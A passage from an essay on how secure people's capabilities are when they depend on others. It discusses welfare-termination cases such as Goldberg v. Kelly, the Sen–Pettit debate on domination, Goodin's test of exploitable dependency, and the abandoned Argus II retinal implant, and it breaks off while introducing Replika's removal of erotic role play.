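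As before, *c*(*t*) is a person's level of a capability and θ is the threshold. Let *f*(*t*) be her fallback, the level she could reach if the supply ended at time *t*. With the allowance, *c*(*t*) stays the same every year while *f*(*t*) falls, so an assessor who measured only *c*(*t*) would see nothing wrong. This suggests two ways to make a capability secure. One is to make ending the supply harder or less likely. The other is to keep *f*(*t*) at or above θ, so that she stays at or above the threshold even if the supply ends. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly skills fade, which will differ from skill to skill.

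A capability still counts when somebody else supplies part of it, because outside conditions are part of the definition of a capability for everybody. A healthy, educated adult cannot vote unless other people print the ballots, staff the polling station and count the votes. Nussbaum goes further and holds that people with severe cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them. The surrogate may even supply part of the *internal* capability, for example by voting on behalf of a person who is unable to make the choice.

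Nussbaum makes that allowance only for people who cannot develop enough capacity for choice on their own. It does not permit a government to leave children illiterate and appoint somebody to read to them. She says that people who are well nourished, but have no power to reason and plan about their own health and nutrition, are "being taken care of the way we take care of infants". So help with a capability is acceptable, and sometimes a duty, but a supplier can meet all of a person's needs and still give her too little say.

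### Stopping a welfare payment

In New York in the late 1960s, a public welfare payment was hardly more secure than the private loan from Vasanti's brothers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned twenty New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. Fourteen received Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which was partly funded by the federal government, and six received Home Relief, which was funded by the state and local governments. When they sued, no rule required officials to give notice or hold a hearing before stopping payments.

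The disputes concerned both facts and rules. Officials stopped Juan DeJesus's payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, but he maintained that he did not use drugs. Altagracia Guzman risked losing hers because the city said she had failed to cooperate in suing her estranged husband, but she argued that the policy did not apply to her case. Hearing Voices' *Your Constitutional Rights!* recounts that Angela Velez, a single mother of four, lost her home because she could not pay the rent after her benefits stopped.

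The state and city introduced new procedures after the suits began. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with her first. If a supervisor agreed with the doubts, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask for a review by a more senior official. She could send that official a written statement but could not appear before him. If he also agreed, the payments stopped immediately. She could have a full hearing before an independent officer only after the payments had stopped. If she won, she received everything the city had wrongly withheld.

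The Court decided by 5 to 3 that this was not enough and that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped, according to Ballotpedia's *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion gives two reasons that apply to any supply a person lives on. A welfare recipient has no other resources, so a mistaken termination may deprive her of "the very means by which to live" while she waits, even if she is repaid later. And because she must spend her time finding food and rent, she is less able to contest the decision.

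The U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing less formal than a trial. Officials had to tell the recipient why they proposed to end her payments and let her answer in person, since many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper. They also had to let her question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer, though the government did not have to provide one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, with no part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

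Justice Hugo Black dissented. He regarded the payments as charity and found it hard to believe that a promise of charity was the recipient's property when the government denied that she qualified for it. He objected that officials would now have to keep paying some people who had never been eligible, and who would rarely have the money to pay it back. He also predicted that governments would protect themselves by investigating new applicants exhaustively before accepting them. Security may have this drawback in other cases too, because a supplier may be slower to start if it will be hard to stop. Vasanti's brothers may have found it easier to lend to her because they could always change their minds.

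### Reich's "new property"

The majority drew on Charles Reich, a Yale law professor. In *The New Property*, Reich (1964) argued that government had become a major source of wealth in the United States and that the law had not kept up. In 1961 governments at all levels spent about $165 billion, while Americans' total personal income was about $416 billion. By government "largess" Reich meant public jobs, professional licences, contracts and subsidies as well as welfare. For example, New York City charged very little for a taxi medallion, the permit to operate a cab, but had issued no new transferable ones since 1937, so owners could sell theirs for over $20,000.

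Reich pointed out that much of this dependence was involuntary. A worker had to pay social security taxes with money she might otherwise have saved, so her public pension replaced private savings that would have been her own property. Yet courts often treated largess as a gift. They reasoned that a giver who may withhold a gift may also attach any conditions he likes.

His main example is *Flemming v. Nestor*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in 1960. Ephram Nestor had come to the United States in 1913. He and his employers paid into the social security fund from 1936 until 1955, when he qualified for an old-age pension. He had been a member of the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, which was legal at the time. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation and took away the pensions of people deported on that ground. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped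 the payments to his wife, who had stayed behind. The Court ruled that this was constitutional. Congress had expressly reserved the right to alter, amend or repeal the scheme, and the Court held that the system needed this flexibility to adapt to changing conditions.

Reich valued property because it shifts the burden of proof. The state has to justify interfering with what a person does within the bounds of what he owns, while outside them he has to justify himself. Reich wanted largess to have some of the same protection, and he thought legislatures should attach only conditions relevant to a benefit's purpose. He approved of an Illinois court's refusal to let a housing authority exclude tenants for belonging to "subversive" organisations, since the housing was meant to clear slums and shelter people on low incomes. Vasanti's bank loan also had only relevant conditions, because the bank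 was concerned with her repayments and not with who her friends were.

Reich also wanted open hearings, but thought them far from sufficient. He argued that the benefits people's livelihoods and status depended on should eventually become rights. If the government had to revoke one for reasons of public policy, through no fault of the holder, it should perhaps pay compensation, as it does when it takes someone's land. He thought rights were most needed for unemployment compensation, public assistance and old-age insurance. A threshold theorist can agree with that priority without accepting the whole argument, because a family that loses its welfare payment may fall below several thresholds at once, while a taxi owner who loses a valuable monopoly may still be far above them all.

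The article ends with a warning from the American founding era that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Even an official who never makes a mistake can influence how people vote, speak or worship if they know he can stop their income.

### What a hearing cannot prevent

Resnik (2020) notes in *Constituting Security and Fairness* that Reich had proposed substantive as well as procedural limits on how governments could revoke benefits, and that the Supreme Court turned aspects of his ideas into law. *Goldberg* guaranteed only procedural protection. The majority wrote that the hearing had "one function only", to make an initial check on whether the welfare department had valid grounds for stopping someone's payments.

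Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court decided that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Court Hearing Not Required Before Cutting Off Disability Benefits*, George Eldridge had qualified because of chronic anxiety and back strain. He first received benefits in June 1968, according to Justice Powell's opinion, and the agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire in March 1972. The government later decided that he was no longer disabled and stopped the payments, leaving him to seek a hearing afterwards. An encyclopedia entry, *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, remarks that he "could be pardoned for thinking" that *Goldberg* settled his case. The government even conceded that his benefit was property protected by due process, but he lost by six votes to two.

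The Court weighed three considerations: how much the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what it would cost the government. It did not put figures on any of them, but the reasoning can be written as a rough inequality. Let Δ*p* be the reduction in the chance of a wrongful termination, *L* the harm that such a termination does, and *C* the cost of holding the hearing earlier. An earlier hearing is required if

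Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an earlier hearing costs $300 and cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. It is worth holding if a wrongful termination does more than $6,000 of harm. In *Goldberg* the harm was severe because recipients had nothing else to live on. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court expected people who lost them to be less desperate. It also expected that they could turn to welfare if necessary, and thought that medical reports left less room for error than disputes about a welfare recipient's honesty.

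The size of *L* depends on the person's fallback, so the test sensibly gives more protection to people with less to turn to. But the judges considered the fallback of disabled workers in general, and Eldridge's own was much worse. Brennan noted in his dissent that after the payments stopped, the family lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The balancing is also hard to predict. Black had complained in 1970 that there was "nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be", and *Mathews* partly bore out his complaint. A rule that judges may rebalance makes people who have to plan around a benefit less secure.

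A bigger limit is that the legislature can abolish a programme altogether. In 1996 Congress abolished AFDC, which had about six million recipients around the time of *Goldberg*, according to figures in Black's dissent. The Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act replaced it with fixed grants to the states, generally barred the use of federal money to support a family for more than five years, and declared that the new programme entitled no individual or family to assistance. The act still required each state to explain how people harmed by its decisions could get a hearing. But a hearing could not have saved anyone's AFDC payments, because it tests whether an official has applied the rules correctly, and the rules no longer provided for those payments.

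*Goldberg* was still a gain for recipients. NCLEJ, the legal organisation that argued the case for them, reported on the ruling's fortieth anniversary that many public programmes had adopted its basic holding and that it remained good law. *A New New Property* credits Reich with preparing a revolution in procedure but finds that procedural rights have done little for people on low incomes, who have faced repeated cuts in antipoverty programmes. It argues that Reich's main aim, to give people who depend on government assistance the security that landowners have long had, was never achieved.

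The Court's point in *Nestor* about flexibility has some force, since populations age, prices change and some schemes work badly. On the security reading, a government owes people the capability, and a programme is only a means to it, so the government may end a welfare programme if the people who relied on it can still count on staying above the threshold, whether through another benefit, a job or their own savings. Supporters of the 1996 act expected paid work to replace welfare for many families. To assess that expectation, we would need to know how many of them found work and how easily they could lose it, since a mother who moves from welfare to casual employment may have exchanged one insecure income for another.

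Asha faces the same danger. Her law binds the health service, but parliament could repeal it, and proving that she has a heart condition would not stop the repeal. A year's notice would give her time to find another source of tablets or campaign against the repeal. If no other source existed and the campaign failed, she would be in Beth's position a year later.

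## The person who needs help to leave the house: dependence on goodwill

The law entitles Asha to her tablets and Beth relies on a firm's goodwill, but both women can climb the stairs this morning. Amartya Sen held that people in such positions can have the same capability, even if they differ in some other kind of freedom. His example is a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. He used it in a 2001 reply to the political philosopher Philip Pettit and again in *The Idea of Justice* (2009).

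In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash describes Sen's three versions of the case of a woman who needs help to leave the house. In the first, nobody helps her, so she stays at home. In the second, volunteers who act out of goodwill always help her. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. She can go out whenever she wants in both the second and third versions.

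On the capability view, the woman with volunteers and the woman with servants have the same freedom to go out, and the housebound woman lacks it. Pettit would instead put the woman with volunteers in the same group as the housebound woman. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which counts people as free only if they do not depend on anyone else's permission. The woman with servants is therefore free to go out, but the woman with volunteers is not, because she depends on their goodwill.

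Sen concludes that we need both views. With only the capability view, we would overlook the difference between volunteers and servants. With only the republican view, we would overlook the difference between going out every day and never going out, which probably matters more to the woman.

### Domination

Republicans object to domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a person suffers domination in a choice if another agent can interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing one of her options, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misleading her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The other agent does not have to interfere for her to be dominated. Pettit's leading example, according to Qizilbash, is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything a wife could do at the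 time, and forbids only macaroons. But he could restrict her whenever he liked, so for Pettit she is not free.

Pettit is mainly concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He asks that these choices be adequately secure, not perfectly secure. By what republicans call the eyeball test, people have enough security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer because of it.

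Pettit's definition of interference is not straightforward to apply to a volunteer who stops coming, because he only stops helping the woman and does not lock her door. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticisms of republicanism Pettit is answering, thinks interference always means either invading someone's body or property or leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. By that standard, a volunteer who quits has interfered only if the woman was entitled to his help. But suppose the volunteers tell her that they dislike driving her to her brother's house and might stop helping her if she insists. They have then attached a penalty to one of her options, which is interference on Pettit's definition. Their power over her lies mainly in being able to set terms like these.

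The woman could also get help from a social security scheme. Goodin (1985) argues in *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* that families must have discretion over the resources their members need from them, while officials who administer welfare rights need not have it. If the woman had a legal right to helpers, and officials had to provide them regardless of what they thought of her, she would be in much the same position as the woman with servants. Her remaining worry would be Asha's, that parliament might repeal the law.

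### Pettit's defence of Sen

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, argued that Sen's own theory of freedom leads to the republican conclusion. For Sen, a person is free on an issue if her preference is decisive, meaning she gets what she prefers because she prefers it and not by luck. She need not bring it about herself. For example, doctors who follow an unconscious patient's known wishes respect her freedom, and police who prevent street crime can serve the freedom of residents who do nothing.

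Sen requires a preference to be decisive whatever its content. If someone would get A by preferring A, but would not get B by preferring B, he isn't free to choose between them. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison. Pettit adds that a preference must also be decisive whatever the context, and above all that getting what one prefers must not depend on anyone's favour. He argues similarly that if freedom could depend on favour, someone whose plans are blocked because he keeps offending powerful people could become free by learning to flatter them, which Pettit finds absurd.

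The two cases are less alike than Pettit suggests. A prisoner who comes to like his cell has gained no new options, whereas the flatterer may now be able to travel or study as he pleases, for as long as the favour lasts. Sen could say that the flatterer has gained capabilities but lost some dignity, and Wolff and de-Shalit's test of a genuine opportunity would take that loss into account. The argument shows that capabilities which depend on favour are fragile and involve a loss of dignity, but not that they aren't capabilities.

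Pettit's other example is more persuasive. An oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his very poor subjects. He gives them food, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises helicopters for public travel and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals in the world. He doesn't mind if people decline any of this. Pettit accepts that the subjects have good prospects of functioning well, and that the ruler may be very likely to remain generous. He still denies that the subjects have the corresponding capabilities, because the ruler is not bound to continue. In a second version, which Pettit expects most readers to find repellent, people can improve their prospects by fawning on the ruler, his family and his favourites.

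He also considers whether it would be enough to guarantee that everyone functions well, without letting anyone opt out. He thinks it would not, because an agency that could stop people from opting out could presumably also stop them from opting in, so they would have to keep its goodwill.

Qizilbash reports that in 2009 Sen took Pettit to be raising a serious objection to the capability approach rather than defending it. Sen replied that republicans have a "single focus" understanding of freedom, whereas freedom has several aspects, including the opportunity to do things. Pettit has said that he regiments the word "freedom" for his theory, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The rest is about whether the ruler's subjects have gained capabilities at all, and here Sen seems to be right. A girl who learns to read from one of the hired teachers has an internal capability that the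 ruler cannot easily take back. Even the helicopter passengers can do things they could not do before. Pettit is right that something is missing, but it would be clearer to say that their capabilities are insecure.

Qizilbash proposes a way to distinguish having servants from relying on volunteers without using the republican idea of freedom. Sen's comparison concerns a single functioning, moving around. If we also consider self-respect, and the woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers, then she has one more capability with servants than with volunteers. Nussbaum's list already includes the social bases of self-respect. The proposal works if dependence damages the woman's self-respect. But if she has known the volunteers for thirty years and thinks of them as friends, it may not, and then the two cases look the same again even though the volunteers have as much power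 over her as before. The phrase "social bases" helps a little, since it refers to how society treats her rather than how she feels.

### Abilities that come through other people

The woman can go out only because other people help her, and many other abilities depend on people in the same way. Foster and Handy (2008), in *External Capabilities*, describe a farmer who uses an internet connection to follow crop prices at nearby markets, which lets him get a better price from middlemen or bypass them. He regularly shares the prices with the farmer next door, a good friend. The neighbour can then also sell on better terms, but only because of the friendship. Foster and Handy call this kind of ability an external capability.

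Another of their examples comes from earlier work by Kaushik Basu and Foster on "proximate literacy". Someone who cannot read can still learn what a new medical centre offers if a relative reads its pamphlet to her. She gets much the same information as a literate person without gaining the internal capability of reading.

Foster and Handy define external capabilities as abilities to function that depend on direct relationships in which one person has access to another's capabilities. They exclude government services and ordinary purchases. The woman with volunteers therefore has an external capability, while help from the state or from paid servants is harder to fit under the definition. An AI system that read the pamphlet aloud would fit only if the definition were extended, since the system is not a person. When Foster and Handy discuss technology, the relationship is still between people,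 as when fishermen in India use mobile phones to guide their friends to the best fishing.

The concept was meant to count benefits that policy makers miss. For example, a survey that asked only who had an internet connection would leave out what the neighbour had gained. But his access to prices is less secure than his friend's. Jackson (2014) uses the term more broadly in *External capabilities and the limits to social policy*, and observes that people lose external capabilities if the social context they rely on disappears or if they move away from it, whereas they take internal capabilities such as literacy with them. The neighbour would stop receiving prices if the two men quarrelled or his friend gave up farming.

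A government could improve what the neighbour would fall back on if the friend stopped sharing, for example by broadcasting crop prices on the radio. Similarly, it could offer reading lessons to the person who depends on her relative. Both measures would reduce what someone would lose if the relationship ended, though they would not make the relationship itself more secure. Nor could a government make the neighbour's supply of information secure by ordering the friend to keep sharing, or at least not without turning the friendship into unpaid work.

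### Five conditions of robustness

If Sen is right that the woman with volunteers has a capability, and Pettit is right that it is defective, we need a way to describe the defect. *Capabilities as Substantive Opportunities and the Robustness of Conversion Factors* (Byskov, Kramm and Östlund, 2024) proposes five conditions. Its "conversion factors" are the personal, social and environmental circumstances that help or hinder a person in turning an opportunity into a functioning. Its notion of robustness is broader than Robeyns's. The conditions give roughly these results for Sen's example, with a legal right to helpers added.

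| Condition | Volunteers | Legal right to helpers | Paid servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition for a finite capability | Only if there are enough volunteers for everyone | Only if the budget covers everyone entitled | Yes, while she can afford them |
| Lasting enabling conditions | While the volunteers remain able and willing | Until the legislature changes the scheme | Until her money runs out |
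| Decisive control and preference | Yes, as Sen describes the case | Yes, if she decides when to go | Yes |
| Independence of content and context | Doubtful | Yes, if the rules ignore where she goes and why | Yes, while she can pay |
| No dependence on favours | No | Yes | Yes |

Competition for help is easy to miss if we look at one person at a time. Suppose a village has four volunteers and ten people who need help. On any Saturday, each of the ten can go out if most of the others stay at home. An assessor who visited them separately could conclude that all ten were able to go out, although six would have to stay at home if everyone tried.

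Sen stipulates that the woman can go out whenever she wants, which covers the third condition, but he does not say whether the volunteers would take her wherever she wanted to go. They might be happy to drive her to church but reluctant to drive her to a protest against the church. Her preference would then be decisive only for some destinations, and she might not find out which until she asked. The fourth condition overlaps with the fifth, since Pettit treats dependence on favour as one way of depending on context, so simply counting the conditions a supply meets would penalise the volunteers twice for the same fault.

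Byskov and colleagues describe two ways of using the five conditions. On the binary view, a person has a capability only if all five hold, because otherwise some obstacle remains between her and the functioning. On the incremental view, an opportunity can be more or less substantive, so a person can have a capability to a greater or lesser degree.

The binary view has the fault that Sen found in republicanism. The woman with volunteers fails at least one condition, so she has no capability to go out, which puts her in the same category as the woman who never goes out. If we also read the second condition strictly, almost nobody would have any capabilities. Even the woman with servants would lack the capability to go out, because she could go bankrupt.

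The incremental view preserves both comparisons that Sen wanted to make. The woman with volunteers is much better off than the housebound woman and somewhat less secure than the woman with servants. The difficulty with this view is combining the conditions. If we added up scores, excellent results on four conditions could hide a total failure on the fifth, just as a high average can hide a serious risk of falling below a threshold. A threshold theorist could avoid this by setting a minimum for each condition, while still giving credit for improvements that fall short of it.

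### When someone can exploit a dependency

The philosopher Robert Goodin gives a shorter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* quotes it from his 1988 essay "Reasons for Welfare". He lists four conditions, all of which must hold if a dependency is to be exploitable:

- the relationship is asymmetrical;
- the subordinate party needs the resource that the other party supplies;
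- she depends on some particular supplier for it;
- the supplier has discretionary control over it.

Beth's dependence on her tablets meets all four. She needs the firm far more than it needs her, she would be ill without the tablets, nobody else in the country makes them, and the firm may end the scheme for any reason.

Since all four conditions are necessary, removing any one of them would be enough. The disabled woman might have something the volunteers need in return, such as a spare room or a skill she can teach. She would need less help if the council built ramps and ran accessible buses. She could find more volunteers, so that none of them was indispensable. Or she could gain a legal right to help, which would take away the supplier's discretion. Vasanti's bank loan did something similar, because the bank could not demand its money back on a whim.

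Having more volunteers may protect her, even though she still relies on goodwill. If twenty people who do not know one another help her, none of them gains much power over her by threatening to stop. But if all twenty belong to the same church and its pastor draws up the rota, she again depends on a particular supplier.

A state welfare scheme protects its recipients less than its defenders sometimes suggest. The state is far more powerful than the recipient, she needs the money, and she often has nowhere else to get it. A welfare right removes only one of Goodin's conditions, discretion. If the legislature can easily repeal the right, or officials can interpret it as they please, the recipient has no other protection. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, explains that Goodin nevertheless thought such rights also protect people from exploitation in the market, because people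 with enough to live on do not have to accept desperately unfair bargains.

A person can be in an exploitable dependency without being exploited. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a surgeon who saves a patient's life for a reasonable fee does not do this, even though the patient had no choice but to accept. The volunteers who ask for nothing do not exploit anyone either. Goodin's test is useful for identifying in advance who could be exploited, but it does not settle whether a person has any complaint if nobody takes advantage of her.

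### Is the possibility of interference enough?

Many philosophers think she has none. *Being Free, Feeling Free* reports an objection from defenders of freedom as non-interference, who hold that freedom depends on the probability of interference, not its mere possibility. If the volunteers have come every day for twenty years and would be ashamed to stop, the woman seems about as free to go out as someone who relies on a bus.

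Pettit reports a related objection from Kolodny, who thinks republicans are troubled only by "some counterfactual world" in which a powerful person behaves badly. Kolodny adds that this kind of worry has no limit, because any sufficiently large group could band together against any individual. Everyone would therefore be dominated all the time, whatever laws a society adopted.

Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If a volunteer coordinator can strike the woman off the list tomorrow, it is possible *for* him to interfere, and he has that power over her today. If there is no such coordinator, it may still be possible *that* one will appear, but she is not yet dominated and should worry only in proportion to the probability. Strangers who could overpower her if they joined forces do not dominate her either, because they have not formed an agent and do not know that the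 others would support them. In Pettit's contrasting example, the racist customers of a café do dominate a newcomer, even if they leave him alone, because each customer knows that the others would back his taunts.

This is a good answer to the charge that domination is everywhere, though some critics want a narrower definition. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that defining domination as the capacity to interfere either counts far too much as domination or makes domination the same as interference. Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* defends Dorothea Gädeke's account, on which one person's ability to interfere with another is domination only if it rests on a structural asymmetry of power. On that account, we would need to know how the woman's society treats disabled people in general to decide whether her volunteers dominate her.

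Pettit is less convincing on the original objection. He shows that the coordinator's power is a fact about the actual world, but not that it matters much if the coordinator is extremely unlikely to use it. He holds that the woman has reason for concern however unlikely that is, but someone who thinks only probability matters will deny this.

A better reply uses the objector's own terms. Suppose the yearly chance that the volunteers stop coming is *q* = 0.1 per cent if the woman behaves as they would like, and *r* = 20 per cent if she does not. If the chances are independent from year to year, she has about a 99 per cent chance of still having help after ten years if she keeps her opinions to herself, and about an 11 per cent chance if she speaks her mind. Anyone who studied the record of a tactful woman would see only *q* and call her help reliable, but whether she is free to speak depends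 on *r*.

So even if freedom depends entirely on probability, we have to consider the probability of interference under each choice a person might make, not only the one she does make. Republicans can accept much of this. *Preserving Republican Freedom* argues that republicans do not object to probability as such, and that where one person has the power to interfere with another, protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario.

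The hardest case is one in which *q* and *r* are both close to zero because the volunteers are devoted to the woman and would help her whatever she said or did. In practice such devotion might not last, since volunteers grow old and the next coordinator may be less patient. But these are more reasons to think that the help is likely to be withdrawn in the long run. If we stipulate that the volunteers and their successors will never change, the woman can plan her life as confidently as anyone else. Any remaining complaint would be about her standing as their equal, and it is not obvious that she would have one.

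Probability seems to matter more to Pettit's standard of adequate security than to his definition of domination. He accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being ostracised, may sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful without any law. In a village where nobody could abandon the woman without disgrace, she might therefore pass the eyeball test with no contract or legal right. The volunteers could still stop helping her, but the prospect of disgrace would make them less likely to.

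Kolodny would ask instead whether the woman is somebody's inferior. He thinks that differences in power are less objectionable if they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. This is a useful addition, because a woman who could change helpers within a week has much less to fear from any of them. But he also holds that a person cannot be inferior to a collective body, since it makes no sense to rank the two together. On his view, she could not be subordinate to the charity that sends the volunteers, however much power it had over her. Many suppliers are organisations, so a theory of secure capabilities cannot rely on inferiority alone.

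### Needing help and being at someone's mercy

Another objection is that nobody is independent. Everyone begins life in the care of others, and many people need care again when they are ill or old. If we make independence the ideal, we misdescribe human life and treat disabled people as failures by a standard that nobody meets. Eva Feder Kittay is one of the philosophers who have defended dependence against this ideal. Cockburn describes her idea of "nested dependencies", in which a child depends on a parent, and the parent, who cannot earn while caring for the child, depends on the state for income. Nussbaum also thinks that some people depend on others asymmetrically all their lives, and that a theory of justice has to allow for this.

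Some of Pettit's earlier writing gives grounds for the objection. In a passage from his 1997 book that Qizilbash quotes, Pettit defines socio-economic independence as having what one needs to operate "normally and properly" in society without depending on other people's beneficence. He also writes there that someone who desperately needs particular people's help will put up with petty interference and do anything to placate them. This may well be true of the woman who has only volunteers, but it is much too sweeping as a description of disabled people in general, since plenty of them employ assistants, quarrel with them and replace them.

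Republicans reply that they object to unchecked discretion, not to need. Pettit has since accepted that many forms of interdependence are part of life, and he now prefers the word "independency" because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. Goodin, too, called total independence an "illusory ideal". Sen's example supports the reply, because republicans count the woman with servants as free even though she needs as much help as the woman with volunteers. A commuter who isn't disabled also depends on drivers, signallers and engineers, but she rarely thinks about it because none of them can keep her off the train for her opinions.

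The reply also fits Sen's point that people can be free through what others do for them. *A life of one's own* (2014) applies republican ideas to disability and argues that they fit well with the concerns of the disability rights movement. It proposes rights to social participation, to opportunities for civic contribution and to democratic contestation. If the woman can challenge how a service treats her and get it changed, she has some control over the help she still needs.

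Sometimes a society creates the need for help. Nussbaum warns that talk of a person's need for care can be "a ruse", because many people with impairments could live as independent adults if others designed public space to suit them. A wheelchair user who needs two people to carry her up the library steps may be able to enter on her own if the library has a ramp.

Some discretion is unavoidable, however. A carer who helps someone wash, eat and calm down when she is frightened has to use judgement all day, and no statute could specify each decision. Goodin argued that families *must* have discretion. A person with a severe cognitive disability may also be unable to complain if a carer misuses that discretion. A government cannot remove it, but it can make sure that somebody else is watching. It could send regular visitors, give relatives a way to complain and make it easy to change carers.

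Sen sets aside a problem with the paid servants, who *have* to obey. If this means they cannot leave, the woman is secure only because she dominates them. If they can leave, she depends on their willingness to stay, although good wages give them a reason to do so and she can hire others. Nussbaum insists that carers must also reach the threshold of capabilities, and that the burden of care can be crushing.

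It would be better to place the duty on an institution than on individual helpers. Any helper could resign after giving notice, and the institution would have to find a replacement. The woman could count on getting out of the house, and neither she nor any particular helper would have power over the other.

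## A retinal implant, an AI companion and a suspended model: supplies that were withdrawn

An institution can replace a helper who resigns, but if the institution itself fails, everyone who relies on it loses their help at once. This happened around 2020 to several hundred blind people with an electronic eye implant called Argus II. The implant was not an AI system, but it is relevant here because its users stood to lose a bodily functioning and enough years have passed to see what became of some of them. AI suppliers have since withdrawn companions that people were attached to and models that they used for work, although several of these came back within days or weeks.

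### The Argus II retinal implant

Second Sight Medical Products, a Californian company, made the Argus II implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small wearable computer, the video processing unit, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. In 2013 Argus II became the first artificial vision device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. Press reports usually put the number of users at more than 350. *Visual Prosthetic Development and Implantee Needs* (2024) gives 388, including people in clinical trials, a figure supplied by Cortigent, which now holds the technology.

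The implant gave its users a crude kind of sight. *Effects of the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System* summarises tests in which observers rated how well users managed 35 tasks with the device on and off. On average, 24 of the tasks were easier with it on and 2 were harder. The tests involved few patients and took place in clinics. The surgery was risky. Doctors followed 30 patients for five years, and 12 of them had serious complications. But only two of the 30 devices failed in that time.

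Fierce Biotech reports that Second Sight began to phase out its Argus II retinal implant in 2019 and then nearly collapsed. In March 2020 the company laid off nearly 80 per cent of its workforce and announced that it would wind down, according to Upworthy Science. Ross Doerr, who had the implant, found out only because a vision therapist at the company told him that her whole department was being cut. The few remaining staff seem to have rarely answered questions from him or from another user, Jeroen Perk.

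The wider public learned of this in February 2022, when the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a year-long investigation by two journalists. Strickland and Harris (2022) recall in *How an investigation gave voice to people* that Strickland had praised the device in the same magazine in 2011. Repairs and replacements had since stopped. *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Second Sight told the magazine that, with little money and fewer staff, it "was unable to continue the previous level of support and communication".

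Users had little to fall back on. When Perk's video processing unit broke, he searched online forums for spare parts. Doerr's device still worked, but he mostly stopped using it, partly because he was angry with the company and partly because he feared wearing it out. An assessor who tested him with the device on would have found that he could see a little, but in daily life he gave up much of that sight to make the device last. Wolff and de-Shalit describe this kind of sacrifice as a cost of insecurity.

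A broken implant can also leave someone worse off than if they had never had one. Doerr could not have an MRI scan because the magnetic field might have interacted with the hardware in his eye. BioEdge quotes *IEEE Spectrum*'s warning that a defunct implant may cause medical complications and be painful or expensive to remove.

In 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-delivery implants, and the combined company became Vivani Medical. Before the merger, Nano Precision's chief executive, Adam Mendelsohn, told the BBC that he intended to make the users' situation "one of our priorities". Vivani's main business became drug delivery, and it moved the vision technology into a subsidiary, Cortigent, to develop a brain implant called Orion. By 2024 six people had received Orion in trials, and three of them still had it.

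In 2025 Shirian, Yuan and Rachitskaya published a long-term follow-up of 13 Argus II users at the Cleveland Clinic. None still used the device, but nearly half said they would have it implanted again, according to a summary on Lightnews (2025). We can't infer from 13 patients what happened to the other 375, and people may have stopped for reasons other than the lack of repairs, such as disappointing vision. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* reports a survey of ten people whose periods of use ranged from under four years to about ten.

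Nearly half of the patients were willing to go through it again, which is evidence against a very strict version of the security reading. If regulators had allowed the surgery only with a guarantee of lifelong repairs, a small company probably could not have offered it, and these patients would have had no artificial sight. They needed a better arrangement for what would happen if the company failed.

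Doerr says that Second Sight had promised lifetime support. He told Science Friday that disabled people learn that this means "the life of the company making the promise". A user could in principle sue over a broken promise, but a company without money or engineers cannot repair an eye implant, even if a court orders it to. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, whom BioEdge also quotes, makes the same point about moral duties and concludes that patients should give informed consent to the economic and technical risks as well as the medical ones.

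Consent would help people choose, but it would do nothing for someone whose implant has failed. For a blind person with no other treatment, the risk may also be involuntary in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense. Sandberg's argument shows that the duty cannot rest with the company alone. It could rest with a health service or an insurer. The maker could also pay into a repair fund with each sale, and deposit its designs and software with a third party that could pass them to another manufacturer.

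### Replika

A supplier can withdraw what people valued in a service while the service keeps running. Replika is an app in which people design an avatar and chat with it. For about $70 a year, users could make the avatar a romantic partner and engage in erotic role play. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user called Butterworth, who had been in a relationship with his avatar, Lily Rose, for three years and was "married" to her in the app. In early February 2023 the avatar began to rebuff him, which is how he learned that the company had removed erotic role play.

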